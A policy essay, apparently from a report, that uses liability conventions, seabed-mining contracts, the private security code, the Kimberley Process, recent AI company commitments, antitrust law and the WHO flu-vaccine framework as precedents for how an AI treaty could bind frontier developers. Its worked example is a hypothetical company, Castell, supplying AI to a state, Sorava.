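National courts enforce these duties. Victims of a nuclear accident must normally sue in the country where it happened, while victims of an oil spill sue in the country where the oil caused damage. Other treaty members must recognise the judgment. Sorava would want the oil rule, because its hospitals could then sue Castell in Sorava.

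The caps can be far too low for a catastrophe. Japan belonged to none of the nuclear conventions at the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, and its own law set no cap. It required the operator to have ¥120 billion of cover, but compensation has passed ¥10 trillion, and the company could pay only because the government advanced most of the money. An earlier oil convention capped the shipowner's liability for the Amoco Cadiz spill at about $17 million. French victims instead sued the owner's American parent company in Chicago, outside the convention, and won roughly $200 million in 1992, 14 years after the spill.

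The funds that supplement the oil convention come closer to making companies owe a duty directly to an international body. Any firm that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute, and the main fund can sue a firm that does not pay. An AI treaty could charge the companies that buy the most computing power and put the money in a fund for victims.

The United States never joined these oil conventions, but it joined a newer nuclear one, which helps protect American reactor suppliers from lawsuits abroad. Chipmakers and cloud companies might support an AI convention for the same reason. Sorava should be wary of that bargain, because if a small developer released a dangerous model, the cloud company whose servers were used to train it might be the only firm with enough money to pay for the damage.

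### Seabed contracts and their sponsors

Companies owe more direct duties when they mine the seabed beyond national waters. Under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages them. A private company needs a contract with the Authority and sponsorship from the state of its nationality. If another state or its citizens effectively control the company, that state must sponsor it too.

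The contractor owes compensation for the actual damage its wrongful acts cause, with no cap. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), can hear disputes between a contractor and the Authority. Member states must enforce its decisions as they would judgments of their own highest courts (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17*, 2011). Sorava would value this because it could enforce an award wherever Castell had property.

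The first test of what sponsoring states owe came when Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but feared that an accident could cost more than it could ever pay. The Authority's council asked the chamber for advice, and the chamber responded in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

The chamber held that a sponsor must use due diligence to make the contractor comply, and that this duty becomes stricter as the risk rises or scientific knowledge improves. The sponsor needs laws, regulations and administrative measures for as long as the contract lasts, because a private agreement with the contractor is not enough. Its environmental rules must be at least as strict as the Authority's. The sponsor also has duties of its own, such as taking precautions and making sure that victims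 can seek compensation.

Poor states generally have the same duties as rich ones because the chamber feared that mining companies would otherwise look for "sponsors of convenience", much as shipowners look for lenient registries.

A sponsor owes money only if it failed in its duties and that failure caused the damage. Suppose a contractor causes $500 million of damage and can pay only $50 million. If the sponsor regulated it properly, nobody has to pay the other $450 million. The same is true if the sponsor was careless but the accident would have happened anyway. Some governments argued that the sponsor should cover whatever the contractor could not, but the chamber found no basis for this in the convention or in general international law. ITLOS suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund. Drafts of the Authority's mining rules include a compensation fund, but Eco-Business' *UN regulator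 delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that members postponed the rules again in July 2026.

The nuclear conventions handle this problem better because the home state must make up for missing insurance even if it regulated the plant perfectly. The amount is limited, but Sorava could collect it without proving anything about Norland's conduct.

### The Metals Company goes to Washington

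Nauru sponsored Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), which signed a 15-year exploration contract with the International Seabed Authority in July 2011. NORI now belongs to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to help companies mine the deep seabed under American law. The Metals Company soon announced it would seek permission to mine through its American subsidiary, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and the American subsidiary has no contract with the Authority.

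The Authority could only investigate the subsidiaries that had signed contracts. In July 2025 its council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their terms, and in March 2026 it told NORI that it was one of them. NORI's contract was due to run out in July. On 5 June the company sued the Authority in the chamber's first case of this kind.

Six weeks later, the chamber rejected NORI's request to halt the inquiry (Hong, *Before Exploitation Begins*, 2026). It ordered the Authority to explain its procedures and questions and to give NORI reasonable time to answer (ITLOS, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry*, 2026). The judges also recalled that they may review whether the Authority treats a contractor fairly but may not second-guess how it uses its discretion. The Authority extended NORI's exploration contract the same month.

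The American application has moved ahead separately. In September, conservation groups sued over the US government's decision to certify the exploration part of it, complaining that officials had kept the documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In November, the company said it expected a decision on both exploration and commercial mining by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Other firms are also seeking areas under American law, and The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) compares the areas sought with those the Authority has licensed.

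Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a state cannot escape responsibility by licensing mining outside the Authority. Customary international law still requires the state to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental effects beforehand, and the state now carries that responsibility alone. This is a good argument about what the United States owes other countries, but those duties do not replace the contract. A country harmed by the mining would have to bring a claim against the US government, and the Authority could not penalise the American subsidiary.

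Castell could do the same by moving its most dangerous work to a sister company in a country outside the AI treaty. The treaty should therefore require the parent company to sign and make it answer for every company it controls. Member states could also act against suppliers. Greenpeace wants governments to stop seabed-mining suppliers such as Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch contractor that has agreed to provide technology to The Metals Company's American subsidiary. For AI, withholding chips would serve the same purpose.

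### Decades of talks on corporate duties

In the 1970s, developing countries began pressing for general UN rules on multinational companies, but Daugirdas writes that these efforts had largely fizzled by the mid-1980s. In 2003 a group of UN experts approved a text that would have given companies human rights duties directly, but the governments on the UN's human rights commission said the next year that it had no legal standing. The UN's Guiding Principles of 2011 succeeded partly because they were less demanding. They give states a legal duty to protect human rights, but give companies only a "responsibility to respect" those rights.

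In 2014 Ecuador and South Africa persuaded the UN Human Rights Council to start work on a binding treaty. The council voted 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan voted against, and China, India and Russia voted in favour. A 2017 paper on what the treaty might contain included direct duties for companies, but the first full draft, in 2018, dropped them and would have required states to regulate companies instead. By October 2025 the working group had held eleven sessions without agreeing on a text.

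This is strong evidence that the home states of large companies dislike such duties in general, but weaker evidence about frontier AI. The human rights treaty could affect any business, from clothing makers to mines, and cover nearly every human right. An AI treaty could be much narrower, naming a handful of companies and a few specific duties, as the oil and nuclear conventions do. The United States and China might still refuse it.

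### Two clauses for Castell

An AI treaty could adapt either precedent. Here are the two clauses in outline, with invented amounts.

| | Liability clause | Contract clause |
|---|---|---|
| Castell's duty | Pay for damage caused by the release or theft of a restricted model, even if it was careful | Keep restricted weights secret, and serve Sorava for ten years at $40 million a year |
| Cap | $2 billion per incident, unless Castell acted deliberately or recklessly | None |
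| Forum | Courts of the country where the damage occurs | An international panel, whose awards every member enforces like a judgment of its highest court |
| Security | $2 billion of insurance, with Norland covering any shortfall | A $180 million deposit in a bank outside Norland |
| Penalty | Castell may not train new models while uninsured | $5 million from the deposit for each month without service, and no new training until Castell refills it |

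Suppose thieves steal a restricted model and criminals use it to do $5 billion of damage in Sorava. Under the liability clause, the victims can recover $2 billion. They have to show that the criminals used Castell's model, which could be difficult if several models have similar abilities, but they don't have to show that Castell or Norland was careless.

If Castell publishes the weights deliberately, the cap no longer applies, but Castell's insurer may refuse to pay. Insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and the oil convention lets them do so. Norland's guarantee would then be the victims' most reliable source of money.

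The liability clause does not cover price or service. The contract clause bars Castell from raising the price to $400 million. If Castell cuts Sorava off for refusing to pay, the deposit would cover the extra cost of the $100 million substitute, $60 million a year, for three years. A frontier company might willingly pay $60 million a year to drop an unprofitable customer, so the ban on new training is the more serious threat. Only Norland can enforce that ban inside its own borders.

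Norland could also order Castell to end the service. Contract law in many countries excuses a company that stops a service because its government ordered it to, so the clause would have to say that the deposit is paid out whatever the reason the service ends. Castell could then try to recover the money from Norland. Sorava would get cash, but Castell would still obey the order, as Anthropic did in June, because no international panel could threaten it with criminal penalties. Norland could also forbid Castell to refill the deposit. The contract therefore also needs a promise from Norland not to interfere with the payments.

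### Whether companies should be parties

A company that owes duties under a treaty will also want rights, and it may use them against governments. NORI's case is a mild example, because it is only fair to tell a company what it may have done wrong. Investment treaties go much further and let companies claim damages from states. The tobacco company Philip Morris brought a case against Uruguay in 2010 over its cigarette packaging rules. Uruguay won, and the tribunal made the company pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs, but the case took six years. Castell could afford far more lawyers than Sorava, so the contract should let Castell challenge a penalty but not claim damages from Sorava for regulating AI.

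Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI business, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2023 that technology companies should sign international agreements on AI, because governance cannot work without their involvement. The law professor Simon Chesterman agrees that power is moving from governments to companies, but writes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that international organisations are often ill-suited to companies taking part directly and strongly opposed to it. The UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, passed in 2024, only encouraged the private sector to obey the law.

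Daugirdas thinks states will remain the gatekeepers. More than 90% of international organisations gave private groups some form of access by about 2010, up from 56% in 1990, but states can withdraw that access. When the Gates Foundation became the World Health Organization's second-largest contributor, developing countries led a push for rules on how the organisation deals with private funders. China's 2021 crackdown on its technology companies cut their value by a trillion dollars, and the Pentagon was willing to do serious harm to Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of its models.

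Daugirdas is right that companies take part only on terms that states allow. But China and the United States had power over the companies they were disciplining, whereas Sorava has none over Castell. For a recipient state like Sorava, then, Norland mostly decides the terms on which Castell takes part.

A company can also be bound without becoming a party to the treaty. Developing countries wanted duties for multinationals in the 1970s and have since resisted giving those companies more influence. The seabed system roughly fits both wishes, since NORI has duties and a right to a hearing but no vote on the Authority's rules. Castell could likewise sign a contract under the treaty without becoming a member. A contract would also suit Sorava better because treaty members can usually withdraw after giving notice, as they can from the NPT. A ten-year contract would bind Castell for the full term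 unless it included a right to leave early.

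## Instruments shared by states and companies

A contract under a treaty would bind Castell but give it no part in writing the rules. A hybrid instrument would give it a role alongside governments. Private security and the diamond trade have used such instruments the longest, and companies in both industries took the rules seriously mainly when breaking them meant losing sales.

### From a shooting in Baghdad to a company code

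On 16 September 2007, guards from the American company Blackwater opened fire in Baghdad's Nisour Square, killing 17 civilians by the Iraqi government's count. The State Department had hired the guards to protect its diplomats, and an order left over from the American occupation shielded them from Iraqi courts. It took American prosecutors until 2014 to convict four of them, and President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

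A year after the shooting, 17 states, including the United States, Iraq and China, endorsed the Montreux Document on private military and security companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had initiated it. The document restates existing law on the use of such companies in war and suggests more than 70 practices, but it creates no new obligations.

The Montreux Document on private military companies sorts states' duties by their relation to the company. The contracting state, which hires the company, must still meet its own obligations under the laws of war. It may not hand over tasks that those laws reserve for officials, such as command of a prisoner-of-war camp. The territorial state, where the company works, and the home state, where it is registered, must do what they can to make the company respect the laws of war. The document suggests practices for this,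 including licensing. The United States was both the contracting and the home state for Blackwater, whose guards killed civilians in Baghdad in 2007.

An AI document could also assign duties according to each state's role. Norland would be Castell's home state. Sorava would be both the contracting and the territorial state, and would have its own duties, such as stopping its ministries from reselling accounts to people Castell had blocked. But about 60 states now support the Montreux Document partly because supporting it commits them to nothing new, and Sorava could not enforce a document like that.

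In November 2010, 58 companies, including Blackwater's successor, followed with their own text by signing the International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers. The code restricts guards' use of firearms mainly to defence against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. It also requires companies to vet and train guards, report incidents and accept complaints from outsiders. More than 700 companies had signed by 2013, when signing was free and nobody checked whether signatories complied.

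In September 2013, companies, governments and civil society groups founded an association to oversee the code. Members pay fees and accept monitoring. Only about 135 companies joined at the start, apparently because the code's other signatories did not want to be monitored.

### What the association can do to a company

Companies, governments and civil society groups each hold four of the twelve seats on the association's board, so no group can decide anything alone. It began certifying companies a few years after its founding. An independent auditor first checks the company against a recognised management standard, and the company then gives the association more information about its human rights risks. Staff also monitor members through reports and field visits.

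Someone harmed by a member's guards normally complains to the company first. If the company's procedure is unfair or useless, the association can recommend changes or offer mediation. The board can ask the company to correct a violation and can suspend or expel it for refusing. It cannot award compensation or stop the company from trading. Many complaints have come from guards about their own pay and working conditions, which suggests that local civilians rarely use the system.

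Expulsion from the association hurts a company if its customers care about membership. In August 2013 the State Department said it expected to require membership of companies bidding for the next version of its main contract for protecting diplomats. The existing contract was worth up to $10 billion over five years. Since 2015 Switzerland has required companies that provide security services abroad from Swiss territory to join the code. The Pentagon, a bigger customer than the State Department in Iraq and Afghanistan, required its contractors to meet a similar management standard but not to join the association. A company that worked only for the Pentagon could therefore avoid the association's complaints procedure.

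By the mid-2020s the association had seven member governments, somewhat more than 100 companies and several dozen civil society groups. The governments were Australia, Britain, Canada, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. None of these countries is in Africa or the Middle East, where many of the companies work.

Russia's absence is the most serious. UN investigators found that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed at least 500 people in Moura, Mali, in March 2022. Western governments and researchers identified the foreigners as Russia's Wagner Group. Wagner's customers were governments and armed factions that wanted fighters and had no interest in certification from Geneva. The code therefore improves the conduct of companies that want Western clients but has little effect on those most likely to commit atrocities.

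A code of conduct for AI companies would face the same problem with a developer whose customers want a model without safeguards. There would also be less evidence of some violations than in the security industry, because a shooting leaves witnesses and the theft of a model may not.

### A certificate for every parcel of diamonds

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for weapons with diamonds. Campaigners, led by the British group Global Witness, publicised this in 1998. Jewellers feared a consumer boycott, and African governments worried that one would hurt an industry that employed many of their citizens. In May 2000, diamond-producing countries in southern Africa met in the South African town of Kimberley to work out how to keep rebel diamonds out of the market.

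The resulting Kimberley Process began on 1 January 2003. It works as follows:

1. The exporting government checks that a parcel of rough, or uncut, diamonds contains no conflict diamonds. It seals the parcel and issues a numbered certificate that is hard to forge.
2. Customs officers in the importing country check the seal and certificate and confirm that the parcel has arrived.
3. No participant may trade rough diamonds with a country outside the scheme.
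4. Governments exchange figures on production and trade. Teams from other governments, the industry and civil society also visit to review each country's controls.

The Kimberley Process is a diamond trade scheme that operates without a treaty. Each government puts the scheme into its own law, as with the chemical weapons rules, and a diamond company answers to its own country's customs service. The scheme has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one participant. They include all the major producers and trading centres, so a country outside the scheme has almost nobody to sell diamonds to.

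World Trade Organization (WTO) rules normally forbid members to ban imports or to treat one member's goods worse than another's. In May 2003 the WTO granted a waiver for the Kimberley Process diamond scheme, backdated to January, and members have since renewed it. The waiver removed the legal doubt before anyone brought a case. Parties to an AI treaty that restricted trade with outsiders could request a similar waiver, although China, the United States or any other WTO member could object.

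The diamond industry added a system of warranties through the World Diamond Council, a trade body it had formed in 2000. Government certificates cover only rough stones, so the warranties extend to cut stones as well. Every invoice for diamonds or diamond jewellery sold to another business states that the stones came from legitimate sources and did not fund conflict. Companies keep records of the warranties they give and receive, their own auditors check those records, and trade bodies can expel dealers who cheat.

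A warranty is only as reliable as the previous seller's word, and the auditor works for the company. Still, dealers who make a false statement on an invoice risk a fraud claim, and expulsion from a diamond exchange cuts them off from their usual trading partners.

### Whether the scheme stopped conflict diamonds

Estimates of conflict diamonds' share of the world diamond trade in the 1990s ran from 4%, the industry's figure, to about 15%, the figure campaigners preferred. The industry now puts the share below 1%. Much of that fall came from the end of the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone in 2002, before the Kimberley Process issued its first certificate.

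Better evidence comes from Sierra Leone's official diamond exports, which rose from about $42 million in 2002 to $142 million in 2005. Peace let more people mine, but a government certificate also gave dealers a reason to sell through legal channels, where the state could tax them. The scheme also enforced its trade ban in July 2004, when it expelled the Republic of the Congo for exporting far more diamonds than its mines could plausibly produce. It readmitted the country in 2007.

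That case depended on comparing production with exports, much as Trager and colleagues would compare chip ownership with regulators' reports. For AI, such a comparison would find missing chips more easily than missing models, because trade figures don't show how many copies of a file exist.

The ban works less well against smugglers. The scheme suspended the Central African Republic after rebels seized power there in 2013. In 2014, UN experts estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 carats of diamonds, worth $24 million, out of the country since the suspension. Dealers could mix these diamonds with legal ones in a neighbouring country and obtain a genuine certificate there.

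### The army at Marange

The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. This definition does not cover violence by a government.

In 2006 villagers found a huge diamond field at Marange in eastern Zimbabwe, and thousands of people came to dig. In late 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the field. Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people and then forced others to mine for them. No rebels were involved, so Zimbabwe could argue that these were not conflict diamonds.

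Participants could still object that Zimbabwe had broken the scheme's technical rules by losing control of smuggling. In 2009 they agreed on a plan for supervised exports instead of suspending the country. In 2010 a local campaigner, Farai Maguwu, met the scheme's monitor to pass on information about abuses. Zimbabwean police then arrested him and held him for about five weeks. In November 2011 participants agreed to let Marange exports resume.

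The following month, Global Witness left the scheme, which it had helped to start, arguing that the certificates reassured customers about diamonds that funded violence. Other civil society groups stayed, hoping to change the rules from inside. But they and the World Diamond Council are only observers, and governments decide by consensus, so one government can block a change even if every company and campaigner wants it.

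The United States tried and failed to widen the Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds when it chaired the scheme in 2012. A three-year reform effort ended in New Delhi in November 2019 without a new definition. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then created a harder case, because the Russian state and its regional governments own most of Alrosa, one of the world's largest diamond miners. Russia and several friendly governments kept the subject off the scheme's agenda in 2022. Another attempt to change the definition failed in Dubai in November 2025, when governments were still divided over violence by states. The original wording was in place when India took over the chair in January 2026.

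The G7 countries banned direct imports of Russian diamonds from January 2024 without waiting for consensus, then extended the ban to larger Russian stones that had passed through other countries. They could do this because so many of the world's diamond buyers live in G7 countries.

An AI scheme should avoid both faults. If it counted a release as dangerous only when a terrorist or criminal was responsible, a home state could protect its own company or security service from scrutiny. If any one member could block amendments, the list of dangerous capabilities would stop changing as soon as it threatened somebody powerful. Allowing amendments to pass by a two-thirds vote would help, though the states with the most to lose would be less willing to join.

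### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu. Four more, including Nvidia, joined later. The two governments organised the pledge but took on no obligations under it.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to say which severe risks the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. If it could not keep them below that level, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. This restraint promise is stronger than anything in the two later agreements.

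The companies' record was mixed. By late 2025 the American research group METR, which tests AI models, had counted published frameworks from 12 companies. xAI published only a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but did not deliver it until August. Also in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing details of its safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and no official body existed to decide who was right.

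Companies could also rewrite the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Time magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge to stop training a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Anthropic argued that stopping while its competitors continued would help nobody.

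The commitments' one lasting effect was to make it normal for a frontier company to have a written framework, which California then required by law. A voluntary pledge of this sort is most useful to a recipient state as a starting point for drafting legislation.

DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories, although they signed a separate set of Chinese industry commitments in December 2024. Neither text included a way for other governments to complain.

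### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He also circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but their companies did not sign.

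The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. They also promised to give their safety staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) reports that the text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

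The original accord had no dates. In early December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company has to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
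| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Outsiders will be able to see whether a company has met most of these deadlines, which is an improvement on September. But hiring an auditor is easier than finishing an audit, which has no deadline. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can avoid a strict one.

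In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the danger. Pascal has the better case on enforcement, because the companies can miss every deadline without being fined.

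The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue a listed company for false statements about its business. A company that told customers or shareholders it had passed an audit that never took place could face action under both sets of rules. These rules probably would not apply to a company that abandoned the accord and said so.

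Foreign governments gain very little from the accord. It has no foreign signatories, and none of the December deadlines requires reporting to other governments or continuing to serve their citizens. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety in the same week, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and companies together in a joint declaration. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. The states are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

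Published versions of the declaration list different endorsers, and it remained open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is absent from the Dutch list. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. These differences are small in a political statement but would cause serious trouble in an agreement that someone had to enforce.

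Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to have ways to shut down any model operations "within their control", including during training and internal use.

The duty to shut models down does not cover copies that other people have downloaded. This limit matters a great deal for open-weight models, which Mistral, Hugging Face and the German company Black Forest Labs all publish or help others publish. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from such models, but they promise no particular response.

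The governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They also recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Sorava would welcome such a law, but the governments have only recognised the need for one. Governments and companies will share information about serious incidents and explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

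The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. For Mistral, those include the EU's rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable federal standard because Congress has not passed one.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked effective means of enforcement, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Four of the nine companies that signed are American, so they made promises to foreign governments that their own government did not back. If the American government ordered one of them to stop sharing incident reports with France, the company would have to comply.

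All these instruments leave different things out:

| Instrument | Who takes on commitments | Who checks | Penalty | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' code | Companies, with governments and civil society groups on the board | Independent auditors and the association | Expulsion, and loss of some contracts | Russia and its fighters |
| Kimberley Process | Governments, with company warranties | Other governments, customs officers and company auditors | Ban on trade in rough diamonds | Violence by governments |
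| Seoul commitments | Companies | Nobody officially | None | DeepSeek and Alibaba |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Auditors the companies hire | None | Microsoft, Amazon and every foreign company |
| Paris Call | Nine states and nine companies | Evaluators, "where appropriate" | None | The United States, China, Google and Meta |

None of the AI texts contains a promise to supply AI. The Paris Call opens by saying that AI should be "widely available to all", but no signatory commits to a price, a quantity or continued service.

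### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes it hard for all the companies to stop together, which is the obvious response to Anthropic's reason for weakening its pledge. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agree to delay a product, customers have less choice and may pay more, and they can sue for three times their losses. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges against price-fixers and others who plainly rig a market.

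Good intentions are a poor defence for companies that agree to limit competition. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers told its members not to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that it could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI companies that agreed to pause for safety reasons would be making much the same argument.

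Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI companies could likewise protect the leaders from a new rival, or postpone an expensive safety measure, while the companies presented it as a precaution.

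On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), the Associated Press also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

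The subscribers will probably struggle in court if speeches are their main evidence. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that parallel conduct alone does not establish an agreement between companies, so a plaintiff must allege facts that suggest one. The law also allows executives to lobby the government together for rules that would restrict them all. But even a failed lawsuit can be costly, and a company lawyer who reads this one will advise executives to say less to each other.

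Altman is right about much of safety work. Companies can usually share information about attacks, develop common tests and hire auditors without limiting what anyone sells, and everything in the White House accord is of this kind. Amodei has a stronger case for a waiver when companies jointly promise not to train models above a certain size, because that limits output directly.

Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. It could try to use the same power for a pause in AI training, but a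 court might doubt that Congress meant "national defense" to include slowing an industry down.

Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be quicker than an exemption, but it would not bind private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers.

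An American waiver would not protect companies from competition law in the EU or elsewhere. Similarly, the Chinese government's approval might not protect Chinese companies in American courts. When American buyers sued Chinese makers of vitamin C for fixing prices, the companies replied that their government had ordered them to. A jury found against them in 2013, and the court entered a judgment of about $147 million. The companies won only in 2021, when an appeals court dismissed the case out of respect for Chinese law.

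A licensing law avoids most of the antitrust risk. If a country forbids all its companies to train models above a limit, each company can obey the law without making an agreement with its competitors. Each country should therefore apply an international limit through its own law, even if companies helped to draft the limit. The treaty should also require each member to protect foreign companies from antitrust claims over restraint that the treaty requires.

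### A customer large enough to matter

The diamond scheme had real force because a country that lost its certificate lost nearly every lawful buyer. The security code had some force because the State Department was a valuable client and asked its contractors to join. Neither instrument protected people where that pressure was missing, as with diamonds at Marange and security contractors in Mali. Concern for reputation helped start both, since jewellers feared a boycott and security firms feared becoming the next Blackwater, but it did not penalise violators.

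Belfield and others have proposed trade restrictions for AI, which would need wide membership before they worked. The US government could act sooner because it is a large buyer. It could require every company that sells it AI to pass an audit by an auditor the company did not choose. This requirement would also cover Microsoft and Amazon, which sell to the government but stayed out of the accord. It would be a term of purchase, so the government would not need a new licensing system.

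The buyer's wishes would then shape the rules. In 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to press Anthropic to allow more military uses, and Sorava is unlikely to want a safety scheme that creates this kind of pressure. The association for security companies limits this problem by giving companies and civil society groups seats alongside governments. An AI body could also reserve some government seats for recipient states.

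Sorava has little bargaining power alone. If Castell earns $20 billion a year, Sorava's $40 million is 0.2% of its revenue, and losing it would hardly affect Castell. Fifty countries paying the same amount would bring in $2 billion, or 10% of revenue. If they bought together and required their supplier to belong to a certified scheme, Castell would have a good commercial reason to join.

The buyers would still have to be willing to carry out the threat. If the penalty were to cancel existing service, their own hospitals would suffer first. They would do better to bar an expelled company from new contracts but require it to complete its old ones, holding back part of each payment until it did. They would then be using their money to enforce a delivery promise as well as a safety rule. This would work only as long as Castell wanted the next contract, and Norland could still order the company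 to stop.

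## How medicine access schemes bind companies to deliver

None of the AI agreements between governments and companies obliges anyone to supply AI, but drug and vaccine makers have signed contracts to supply poorer countries. Those contracts worked best when the company needed something from the other party, or when other factories could make the product without that company.

### Virus samples in exchange for vaccine

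Influenza changes constantly, so vaccine makers need samples of new strains. National laboratories collect them and share them through a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and it feared that Indonesians would be unable to afford the product. After four years of negotiations, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework in May 2011. It works as follows:

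1. A laboratory in the network sends a sample to a company, and a public database records the transfer.
2. The company must sign a contract with the WHO in return for using the sample.
3. A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. It can donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine output, for example, or reserve at least 10% for the WHO at affordable prices. The percentage is negotiable between 5% and 20%. Other options include donating antivirals and licensing manufacturers in developing countries.
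4. In a pandemic, the WHO receives its percentage as the factory produces it, according to WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness framework*, so poorer countries do not have to wait until rich ones have finished buying.

Companies that use the network also pay for it. Together they owe $28 million a year, and the WHO sets each company's share based on its nature and capacity, as WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* explains. The money goes mainly to laboratories and disease surveillance, and part is for responding to a pandemic.

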